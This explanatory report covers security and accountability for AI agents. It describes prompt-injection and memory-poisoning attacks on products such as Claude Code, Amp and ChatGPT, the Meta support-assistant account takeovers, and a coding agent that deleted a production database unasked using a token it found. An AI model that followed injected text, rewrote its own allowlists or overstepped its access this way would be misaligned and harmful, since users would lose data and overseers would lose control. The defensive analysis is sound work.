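# Opaque generative models inside AI agents, and the case for deterministic guardrails

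## Agents, opaque models and deterministic guardrails

An AI agent is a system in which a generative model, usually a large language model, works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model trigger, such as a database search, an email or a payment. The user describes the task in ordinary language and the model chooses the steps. Companies use agents in areas such as customer support, healthcare and software development.

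The model inside an agent is opaque because engineers cannot derive its behaviour from a specification they can inspect, as they can, with some effort, for a payroll program. When a model only writes text, a person can catch its mistakes before acting on the text, but an agent can enter its mistakes directly into a booking system.

One proposed solution is to leave the model unchanged and put rule-based checks, called deterministic guardrails, between it and the systems it acts on. Researchers disagree about how much of what people want from an agent can be written as rules, and about how many problems remain once the rules are written.

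### The agent loop

Much of the research uses airline customer service as its example, because a popular benchmark, τ²-bench, includes it. In the benchmark, an agent handles requests from simulated customers. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists fourteen airline tools, including functions to search for flights, read a customer's details, book, change and cancel reservations, send compensation certificates and hand the conversation to a human.

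A simple example is an airline service agent that can look up flights and users, cancel tickets and issue refunds. Its policy is the set of rules that determine which actions it may take and under what conditions. One rule is that the agent may not cancel a ticket once the customer has flown any part of it. Otherwise a passenger could fly to Lisbon and then ask for the fare back.

Suppose a customer does ask for that. The agent then goes through a loop:

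1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a text from the airline's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the customer's message. This text is the model's context.
2. The model processes the context and produces an output: either a message to the customer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to run a function with named arguments, for instance `get_user_info` with the customer's user ID.
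3. The harness runs the function against the airline's database.
4. The harness appends the result to the context. In this case it is a ticket with two flights, one of them three days ago.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and produces the next output, which might be a refusal, another lookup or a call to `cancel_ticket`.

This goes on until the model produces a closing message or passes the customer to a human.

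The model only emits text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, so the model never accesses the database directly. A deterministic guardrail runs between steps 2 and 3, when an ordinary program holds the proposed action but has not yet carried it out.

Deterministic guardrails are most useful when an agent's tools have meaningful names. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that some agents work a browser through clicks and keystrokes, and that it makes little sense to write a security rule about a click. For those agents, somebody first has to find a level at which the actions mean something, such as the messages the browser sends to the website.

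### Three kinds of opacity

People who call a language model a black box can mean quite different things by it, and the remedies differ too.

They may mean the internal computation. A language model computes its output from its context using a very large set of learned parameters, called weights. Anyone with the weights can print out every intermediate number, but can't read the reasons for the output from those numbers. A programmer can point to the line of a booking program that deals with flown tickets, but nobody can reliably do the same for a language model.

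They may mean that the outputs vary between runs. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. The effect is considerable over a long task. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) introduces FORGE, a rule-checking monitor for agents, and tests it on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench with four attempts per task. The paper's figures for GPT-5.2 without the monitor work out to 126 successes in 200 attempts, or 63%, but the agent succeeded in all four attempts on only 17 of the 50 tasks. A second language model played the customer, so the agent's own randomness does not account for all of that gap.

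People who call a model opaque may also mean that its provider withholds information about it. A company that rents a model over the internet usually does not know what data went into it or what behaviour the provider rewarded in training. The provider may also change the model without changing the product's name, so an airline that tested its agent in March could be running a different model in May.

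A deployer can remove some of this opacity by holding the model's weights, which is possible with openly released models. The model then changes only when the deployer changes it, and an investigator can rerun the exact version that made a bad decision. The training often stays undisclosed, since many developers release weights without the data. The deployer can also study the model's internal computation, but having the weights does not make it readable.

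Fixing the sampling means always taking the most probable next word, or reusing the same random seed. This removes most of the variation between runs on an identical context, though small rounding differences on shared hardware can still change the choice between two words of nearly equal probability. It does not address training or internal computation. It also has limited benefit because contexts rarely repeat. Different customers word the same request differently, and the output may change with the wording.

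Christodorescu and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on the model itself to enforce rules. First, a model that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still complies with the other 1%, which an attacker can exploit. Second, nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a rule. Third, because models work on continuous numerical representations, attackers can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Making the sampling deterministic does little to help with any of these problems. It replaces a small chance of failure on each attempt with a set of inputs on which the model fails every time, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it.

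### One rule, in a prompt and in code

In τ²-bench, the airline's rule about flown flights is a sentence in the prompt. The older benchmark it is based on words the rule as "If any portion of the flight has already been flown, the agent cannot help". Whether the agent follows the rule therefore depends on the model. *τ²-Bench* (2025) treats an agent's success as dependent on two things, its ability to apply such written guidelines and its communication with the user.

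Prompt writers can give the model more than a one-sentence instruction. A prompt in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) contains a worked example for the model to imitate before it acts on a cancellation. The example lists the current time (15 May 2024), the booking time, the cabin class, the insurance and the flight dates, starting with one on 12 May. It then works through a checklist of the cancellation rules, with a check for flown segments near the end, and concludes that the agent must refuse. This is sensible and probably helps, but the same opaque model fills in the checklist and then acts on it.

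Here is the same rule as a few lines of code inside the cancellation tool:

```
def cancel_ticket(ticket_id):
    ticket = database.get(ticket_id)
    for flight in ticket.flights:
        if flight.departure_time < now():
            return "Refused: the customer has used part of this ticket."
    database.cancel(ticket)
```

The program fetches the ticket, compares each departure time with the current time, and refuses the cancellation if any flight is in the past. This check does not depend on what the customer wrote, how the model interpreted it, or which words the model sampled. The sentence in the prompt makes the model less likely to output a forbidden cancellation, while the code blocks the call without changing that likelihood. The program then adds the refusal to the context like any other result, so the model can explain the problem to the customer or try something the policy allows.

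Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, were surprised to find that benchmark implementations often leave even basic rules out of the tools. They observed that an agent in τ²-bench can cancel a flight that has already flown because the tools don't check for this. Palumbo and colleagues did encode the rule. Across 600 airline runs with FORGE, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the full policy in their prompts, but the monitor still blocked 42 calls over cancellation eligibility. That figure covers all the cancellation conditions, so it gives little indication of how often the models tried to cancel flown flights.

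### Deterministic and learned guardrails

A deterministic guardrail is a check outside the model that applies an explicit, inspectable rule and returns the same result for the same inputs. The code above is one example. Others include limits on the format of a tool call and rules about the order of calls. A learned guardrail is a check by a trained classifier or a second language model. For example, the airline could show each proposed cancellation to another model and ask whether it complies with the policy.

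Hong and colleagues use the words "symbolic" and "neural" for the same division. They describe symbolic checks as deductive and neural ones as inductive, which captures the difference better than randomness does. An engineer can remove all randomness from a classifier so that it always gives the same text the same score, but it is still a learned guardrail. Its verdicts come from patterns in its training examples, and nobody can tell in advance by inspecting it which inputs it will let through. A reader of the coded check can see that it will refuse any ticket with a past departure time.

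Some systems fall in between, with a language model writing the rule and ordinary software applying it. Hong and colleagues count such systems as probabilistic because a model produced the specification. Palumbo and colleagues allow a model to translate a written policy into Datalog, a logic language from database research, but warn that the translation comes with no guarantee and must be validated before anyone enforces it. Under the definition above, the finished rule is deterministic whoever wrote it, since people can inspect it and it gives repeatable results, but it may still be wrong.

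The facts that go into a rule can cause the same difficulty. The flown-flight check needs only the booking database and a clock. Another FORGE rule blocks a booking with checked bags unless the customer asked for bags, so some program has to work out from the conversation whether the customer did. If a language model does this, the verdict is only as reliable as the model's reading of the conversation, even if the rule itself is precise.

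A deterministic guardrail can still be wrong. The code above treats any flight whose departure time has passed as flown, so if the airline cancelled yesterday's flight, the check turns away a stranded passenger with a valid claim. It will do this to every such passenger until someone fixes the bug, but a reviewer can find the bug in the code.

Rules missing from the encoded policy are harder to spot. The τ²-bench policies require the agent to make one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues did not encode that requirement. The agents broke it about as often with the monitor as without it. Among airline turns with tool calls, 34.0% contained more than one call with the monitor and 34.5% without. FORGE enforced the policy it was given, and Palumbo and colleagues explicitly guarantee only that, so an unsafe action will still go ahead if the policy permits it.

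### Terms from computer security

The idea of checking an untrusted program from the outside is much older than language models, and the debate about agents borrows its vocabulary.

A reference monitor is a component that checks every access request against a policy and that the supervised program can neither bypass nor alter. FORGE is an attempt to build one for agents. It holds each proposed action, collects the relevant facts about the action and what led up to it, evaluates the rules, and then releases or blocks the call. The design treats the agent as a black box that may attempt anything, so it doesn't have to explain why the model tries to cancel a ticket. However, every route from the agent to the outside world must run through the monitor. If the airline's agent could also write to the booking database directly, a check inside `cancel_ticket` would provide little protection.

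The trusted computing base consists of the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security guarantees to hold. Security engineers try to keep it small and predictable. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as a program. They ask the reader to imagine building on a bit that works only some of the time. When the flown-flight rule exists only in the prompt, the language model is part of the trusted computing base for that rule. Moving the rule into code removes the model from that base and leaves the check, the database and the software that routes the calls. These can fail too, but engineers know how to test them.

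Least privilege is the principle that a component gets only the access its task needs. The airline agent doesn't need a general email tool or access to the payroll, so it should have neither. The principle is fairly easy to apply to a domain-specific agent, which has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them. For a general-purpose agent, the right level of access depends on each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project and then asks for a summary of it. Only the first request requires permission to write a comment, so a person or a system has to recognize that the permission should lapse afterward.

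Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. A vendor's document might contain an instruction to send internal data to an outside address, and an agent asked to summarise the document may follow it. But agents are useful partly because they pick up instructions as they work, for instance from a tool's documentation, and these arrive in the same context as injected ones. In the airline example, a free-text note on a booking could contain an injected instruction to cancel it. If the customer has flown part of the ticket, the coded check blocks the cancellation. If the trip is next week, the ticket passes the check, and the agent cancels a holiday the customer still wants.

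## Why security problems grow when a model is given tools

Instructions injected into a note can mislead a model whether or not it has tools, but the model can cancel a booking by mistake only if it has a cancellation tool.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that defences designed for systems that turn an input into an output do not fully carry over to systems that take actions. One concern it raises is that an agent may open files, run code or move money before any human reviewer intervenes.

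### One stream of text

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the airline example, the sequence contains the airline's instructions, the customer's message and the note on the booking. The harness can put labels around the note, and developers can train the model to give the airline's text priority. But the labels are also tokens, and the model may not follow them.

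Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack that engineers have largely learned to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs them. The fix is to send the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database can never run the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix. A language model has no separate channel for commands and only predicts the next token from the text so far.

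The post gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. If the model only writes a verdict, the recruiter can check it against the CV. If the model can also send invitations and read other candidates' files, the hidden line may influence those actions too. David C considers the worst case to be whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

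Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave agents open to attack, according to Christodorescu and colleagues. They point to tool descriptions that contain poisoned examples of how to call the tool, which an agent may copy without obeying any instruction. A booking note could similarly mislead an agent with a false claim, such as that the customer agreed to the cancellation by phone. The agent can't use the note without letting it influence what it does.

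### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy when someone with less authority gets it to misuse its own authority. The term comes from an incident that Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which took place at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The customer did not have permission to do this directly.

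Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's, with no way to indicate which it was using. His solution was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries the permission to write to it. The customer has to supply a capability for the output file, and cannot supply one for the billing file without the right to write to it.

The airline agent is in much the same position as the compiler. The airline authorises it to cancel any booking, but each passenger may cancel only their own. If one passenger's message leads the agent to cancel another passenger's booking, the database accepts the request because it comes from the airline's agent.

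Capabilities would help here, since the harness could give the agent access to only the logged-in customer's bookings. But they would not help with the injected note, because it concerns the same booking as the customer's real requests, and the model would still have to distinguish which instructions came from the customer. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises developers to reduce the risk and the impact because they can't remove the problem.

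A user can also exploit an agent without injection, simply by asking. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop with thirty experts in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, and warn that an agent with broad access becomes both the route to the data and the control on who gets it. A user may then persuade it to retrieve records they have no right to see.

### How a corrupted instruction spreads

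Tool results stay in the context, so an instruction injected at step 3 is usually still there at step 30, where it can affect which tools the model chooses and what arguments it gives them. Christodorescu and colleagues list this feedback among the reasons an agent is harder to verify than a model alone. They add that many results come from third-party tools the developer doesn't control, often as free text that ordinary software can't check the way it checks a date or a price.

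Starting a new conversation normally clears the context, but many agents also keep a memory of facts about the user. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which an untrusted document or website planted an instruction in that memory. The app then kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The developers made the theft harder by adding a check on which web addresses the app may contact. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that an agent's memory needs its own protection, since anyone who can alter it can distort the agent's later actions.

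Agents can also hand work to other agents. Suppose the airline's service agent reads an injected note and asks a separate refunds agent to pay out. The refunds agent receives a request from inside the company, with nothing to show that it began as text from a stranger. Jenkins and colleagues want developers to analyse such cascades before deployment. Their recommendation rests on the judgement of a workshop, and they don't measure how often cascades happen.

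### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: reading private data, taking in content that an attacker may have written, and sending information to the outside.

Removing any one of these three capabilities blocks this kind of theft. If the agent never reads untrusted content, the attacker cannot give it the instruction. If it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. If it has no outward channel, the model may still follow the instruction and collect the data, but it cannot send the data to the attacker.

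Each capability is ordinary, so it is easy to combine them by accident. An email assistant, for example, reads a private mailbox that anyone can write to, and it can usually send mail. It is also easy to overlook some of the ways data can leave a system. Willison points out that loading an image or showing the user a link can be enough to leak data, because a web address can contain stolen data.

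He is particularly worried about people who connect tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to tools. Each supplier can secure its own product, but none controls how users combine them. A single tool can also have all three capabilities. GitHub's tool server, for example, could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

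The airline agent has all three too, since it can look up customer records, read customers' messages and reply to them. The airline can't remove the messages or the replies without giving up the service, so the practical option is to limit which records the agent can read. If the harness lets the agent read only the logged-in customer's record, a malicious customer can obtain little that they didn't already have.

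The combination shows whether an agent is exposed to theft, but an agent without it can still do damage. For example, an attacker can cancel a stranger's holiday with only an injected note if the agent has a tool with enough authority.

### A probabilistic part of the trusted computing base

Christodorescu and colleagues require that attackers be unable to influence any part of a trusted computing base, a condition the usual definition does not include. Without outside checks, an agent's model is part of that base for every choice of tool and argument, not only for the flown-flight rule. The model fails the condition because attackers can write some of what it reads.

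A developer can train a model never to send customer data to outside addresses, but the trained model may still do so, though very rarely. Christodorescu and colleagues describe this kind of guarantee as conditional and statistical, meaning that it holds with some probability that depends on the inputs and the surrounding context. A failure rate measured on ordinary customer messages gives little idea of the rate on messages designed to cause a failure.

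Computer security is also built in layers. The hardware keeps regions of memory apart, the operating system uses those regions to keep programs apart, and the programs rely on the operating system. Each guarantee assumes the one below it, so an unreliable model in a lower layer makes the layers above it less reliable too. Christodorescu and colleagues note that proposed repairs such as cleaning free text before it enters an agent's memory, or judging whether a web page is trustworthy, often require a classifier, which is itself probabilistic.

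Security has always relied on probability, but nobody can calculate a model's failure rate in advance, and attackers can raise it by choosing the input. By contrast, the chance of guessing an encryption key at the first attempt is calculable and extremely small, and in a well-designed system a wrong guess doesn't help with the next one.

Human staff are a closer comparison, and Christodorescu and colleagues themselves say that models, like people, are prone to error. Banks trust clerks who make mistakes and sometimes fall for fraud, but they limit what a clerk can do alone. Attackers can also practise on thousands of identical copies of a model, which a fraudster can't do with a clerk.

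Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences on such a foundation may be impossible. They recommend using reliable information from outside the model to correct it. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. They add that even without an attacker, an agent may try to get around a security policy while reward hacking, which means reaching a measured goal by a route nobody intended.

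### What a 1% failure rate adds up to

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. The chance that it gets through 50 steps without one is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 60.5%. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%.

The risk is 9.6% over 10 steps and 63.4% over 100 steps. To reduce the risk over 50 steps to 1%, the developer would have to cut the rate per step to about 0.02%.

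The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. Real mistakes probably cluster. An agent that misreads the refund policy may apply the same misreading throughout a task, while many other tasks contain no errors. Clustering lowers the chance that a given task contains a mistake. With a 1% error rate at each of 50 steps, that chance ranges from 1%, if all the steps always fail together, to 50%, if no task ever contains more than one mistake.

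In the airline results in the previous section, attempts at the same task tended to have the same outcome because some tasks were easier than others. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all four attempts at 17 tasks. If every attempt had been an independent draw at its overall success rate, it would have done so on about 8.

The 39.5% is also the chance of an error, not of damage. A wrong flight lookup usually does no harm, and the agent may correct it at the next step, but a wrong payment is much harder to reverse.

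Attackers increase the risk further because they need only one success and can keep trying until they get it. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63.4% after 100 attempts and 99% after 459. An automated attacker can easily make that many attempts unless something limits the rate. Assuming independence understates the risk, because the attacker can learn from each refusal and reword the next attempt. An attacker who finds a reliable wording can also try it on other companies that use the same model.

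Willison makes a related complaint about vendors who advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security. The rate is measured on a particular collection of attacks, so it doesn't give the chance that a new one will succeed. If each attempt did have an independent 5% chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 attempts. However, David C notes that an attacker who has to refine an attack may leave a trail of failed tool calls, so a company that monitors them could notice the attack early.

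### Eleven attacks on working products

Christodorescu and colleagues describe eleven attacks on agents and related tools and name the security principles each one violated, which in most cases was more than one. The table follows their written accounts, which differ in a few places from their summary table.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data and instructions cross between trusted and untrusted parts only as the policy allows | All 11 |
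| Least privilege | A component gets only the access it needs | 6: Microsoft 365 Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix |
| Complete mediation | Every request gets a check, every time | 4: Microsoft 365 Copilot, DeepSeek, Terminal DiLLMa, Cursor |
| Tamper resistance | Nothing outside the trusted parts can alter them or the policy | 3: ChatGPT's memory, Amp, Cursor |
| Human weak link | The design allows for mistakes by the people who use and run the system | 1: AI ClickFix |

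The eleventh attack, on ChatGPT Operator, appears only in the first row. That row includes all eleven attacks largely because of how the cases were selected, as each involves attacker-controlled text reaching a model. Christodorescu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate different vulnerabilities, so the counts don't show how common each violation is in practice.

Two of the cases suggest that rules outside the model may not be enough. In one, a deterministic rule made Claude Code, a programming agent, ask for human approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown addresses. Its developers had mistakenly left a common network-testing command off the list, so an instruction hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and leak them through that command.

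The other case is Amp, also a programming agent, which kept a list of commands it could run without asking. The list was in a settings file that the agent could edit, so an injected instruction could make it add a harmful command. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from changing such files and requiring human approval for any edit. Without that protection, the list does not meet the definition of a reference monitor, because the program it supervises can rewrite it.

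### Two failures in 2026

In December 2025, Meta announced an AI support assistant for people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reported that attackers could apparently just ask the assistant to change the email address on someone else's account and then request a password reset. According to NDTV's *Hackers Trick Meta's AI To Infiltrate Instagram Accounts* (2026), the affected accounts included the archived Obama White House account and that of the retailer Sephora.

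A few days later, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the scale of the attacks in TechRadar. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) gives more detail from the breach notice that Meta filed in the US state of Maine. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, and the attacks ran from about 17 April until early June.

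The system did not check that the email address supplied by the person requesting a reset matched the one on the account. It sent the reset link to the supplied address, and whoever controlled that address could take over the account. This is a clear case of a confused deputy, because the attackers used the assistant's authority to reset accounts they had no right to reset themselves.

It is less clear how much the language model contributed. Whittaker writes that hackers tricked the chatbot, while Meta says in its notice that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code. Meta is describing its own failure, but its explanation is plausible. If it is right, an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have had the same vulnerability, and the model's opacity had little to do with the failure. On either account, a few lines of code could have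 blocked the request.

Reports also conflict on whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected users. Whittaker describes the flaw as affecting accounts without it, but Engadget reported that accounts with it were vulnerable too. IBTimes UK's *'The Chatbot Asked No Questions'* (2026) found that researchers disagreed. Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

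The April failure had no attacker. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* relays Crane's version of events:

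1. The agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for every operation, including deletion.
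5. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they went too.

Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. In *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, an article for the French outlet Numerama, Baba Aissa (2026) dates Crane's post to 25 April and reports that much of the internet blamed Crane himself. Similar stories have kept appearing, such as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about a deletion that Claude Code allegedly carried out.

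In the PocketOS incident, Railway deleted a volume of live data without asking for confirmation, and it hadn't limited the token to a test environment. Railway also failed to apply least privilege, a more basic safeguard. If it had restricted the token to managing domains, it would have rejected the deletion regardless of what the agent had guessed about the volume.

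## Why responsibility and explanation become harder to establish

The PocketOS deletion involved four companies: PocketOS itself, Railway, the makers of Cursor, and Anthropic, which trained the model. At least three of them could have prevented the loss, and each can blame the others. Finding the missing safeguard doesn't settle who should pay or explain why the agent deleted anything.

Responsibility and explanation are partly independent. A court can order a company to pay without knowing why its agent acted, and an engineer doesn't need to know who is liable to find the step where a task went wrong.

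### Who controls what

The airline whose agent cancelled the holiday because of an injected note might have bought that agent from a developer. The developer might rent its model from a provider, and a reservations company might supply the cancellation tool.

| Party | What it controls | What it can find out afterwards | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, and which version of the model runs | The text the model received and produced, if the provider keeps it | Whether the customer wanted the cancellation |
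| Agent developer | The harness, the prompt, the memory and the list of tools | The sequence of tool calls, if the harness records it | What the training rewarded |
| Tool supplier | What the cancellation tool checks before it acts | That a valid request arrived from the airline's account | The conversation and the note behind the request |
| Airline | The decision to use the agent, its policy and its access | Booking records, complaints, and any logs its suppliers share | The model's training, and often the full context |
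| Customer | Their own request | Their own messages and the cancellation email | Nearly everything in between |

Everyone has a plausible defence. The provider sold a general model and never decided that it should cancel bookings. The developer can't retrain the model, and the reservations company received a valid request from an authorised account. The airline relied on products it couldn't inspect. The customer did nothing wrong but holds the least evidence, and the person who wrote the note may never be identified.

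According to Jenkins and colleagues, people who oversee an agent need the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A supervisor at the airline might have only the authority. The agent can finish before anyone looks, and the record of the important tool call may belong to another company. Jenkins and colleagues also object that existing law assigns duties to roles such as provider, deployer or importer, which don't map neatly onto a task that involves all of them.

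Better records would help, but a full log of the airline agent would contain names, travel dates and whatever customers mentioned about an illness or a funeral. Jenkins and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because the records that make errors traceable are also a form of surveillance. As a direction for research, they suggest layered logs that show each investigator only the relevant part.

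### What the UK regulators found

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), uses the term "many hands problem" for accountability that is fragmented between model providers, system providers and the companies that deploy the systems. The forum brings together the UK regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. The paper is explicitly not a statement of policy, but it is useful on where existing rules may be hard to apply.

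Agents bundle actions that used to be separate. A shopping agent might collect personal data, compare products, accept a contract, pay and pass the customer's details to a courier within seconds. The customer used to make a decision at each of these steps but may now make only one, at the start, so it becomes unclear what they agreed to.

The regulators also expect problems when agents from different organisations exchange data. Once the data has mixed, the organisations may struggle to establish which of them is legally responsible for it, and a consumer may not know which company to complain to. Respondents to the DRCF's consultation added that an error in one agent can pass through several others, which hides its source.

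The regulators are firm that an organisation remains responsible for complying with the law however autonomous its agent is. The gaps are therefore in identifying the responsible organisation and proving what it did. Some industry respondents said that monitoring every step of a multi-agent system is impractical and asked regulators to concentrate on outcomes. Monitoring outcomes is a reasonable way to detect harm, and would reveal that the airline had cancelled a holiday by mistake, but it would do little to settle which supplier's component was at fault.

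The DRCF also raises the possibility of "transparency agents" that would monitor dealings between other agents and keep an audit trail. If these agents also ran on language models, somebody would have to check their records.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Some respondents cited *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, as an example of spreading errors. It is an odd example because the case involved one chatbot that contradicted one web page, but it does address whether a company can deny responsibility for what its automated system tells a customer.

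On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid full fare in both directions and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

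Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

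Lawyers have been cautious about the decision's importance. Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024) told fellow academic lawyers in an email headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases.

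The decision leaves several questions open for agents that act:

- **The kind of wrong.** Moffatt won because of a false statement that Moffatt had relied on. A customer whose holiday disappears hasn't relied on any statement, so the claim would need another basis, such as breach of contract.
- **The other companies.** Moffatt and Air Canada were the only parties. The tribunal had no reason to consider whether an airline could recover its loss from whoever built the chatbot or trained the model.
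- **Reasonable care.** Rivers found a lack of care without hearing how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. A company with extensive test results might argue that it took care and that the failure was too rare to foresee.
- **The customer's own agent.** If a passenger's shopping agent buys the wrong ticket, the airline has misled nobody. The decision gives no guidance on whether the passenger is bound by the purchase.

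Evidence could also be harder to find. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but if an agent cancels a customer's booking in the background, the customer might have only the cancellation email.

### A log, a cause and a reason

People who ask for an explanation of an agent's actions may want different things. The airline's log might record that the agent opened the booking at 14:02 and called `cancel_ticket` at 14:03. If a rule layer checks calls to the tool, the log can also record which rule allowed this one. These entries don't establish what caused the agent to cancel the ticket.

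A causal account describes what would have happened if something had been different. If the agent cancels the trip when the note is present but not when it is absent, the note caused the cancellation. An engineer can establish this by experiment, without understanding the model's internal computation.

Explaining the model's choice would also require knowing why it treated this note as an instruction when it ignored a similar one yesterday. That depends on how the model processed the text, which nobody can read from its weights.

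Even a perfect explanation of one output would leave much of a run unexplained. Suppose an engineer proves that the model called `cancel_ticket` because its context contained the sentence "customer requests cancellation", but the model had written that sentence ten steps earlier while summarising the injected note. The engineer still has to explain the summary, and perhaps why the agent opened the notes at all.

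An agent's earlier steps also change the outside world. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment, ChainSWE, in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the experimenters reset the project to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when the agents had to continue from their own earlier work. An explanation that covered only the model's handling of the current bug would miss the cause of many of the later failures.

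Ordinary programs often stop with an error message at the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, and that the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers test whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and name the responsible agent and the decisive step, usually the earliest step at which a correct action would have led to success. The first widely used dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by groups of cooperating agents, with answers that human annotators agreed on after discussion. Early results were poor. *AgenTracer* reported that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10% accurate, although a small model trained for the task did better.

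Part of the difficulty came from the annotators' answers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the cases and judged the annotators' answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 named the same step as the annotators in 53% of the 15 clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In some of the uncertain cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, two agents shared the fault, so naming a single culprit is fairly arbitrary. In one run, for example, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem.

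A log may also lack the information an investigator needs. Who&When records what the agents wrote but not what they read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its cases. They built a dataset of 220 failures from three agent systems, with full inputs and a working copy of each system. An investigating model, which also knew the correct answer to each task, got these results:

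| What the investigating model had | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The full record, including inputs and system details | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The full record and the ability to rerun the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full records clearly help, but even with everything available, the investigating model named the wrong step two times out of three. The human experts who labelled the failures also disagreed at first, with an initial agreement on the step of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Stronger models than those in this study are now available and may well do better.

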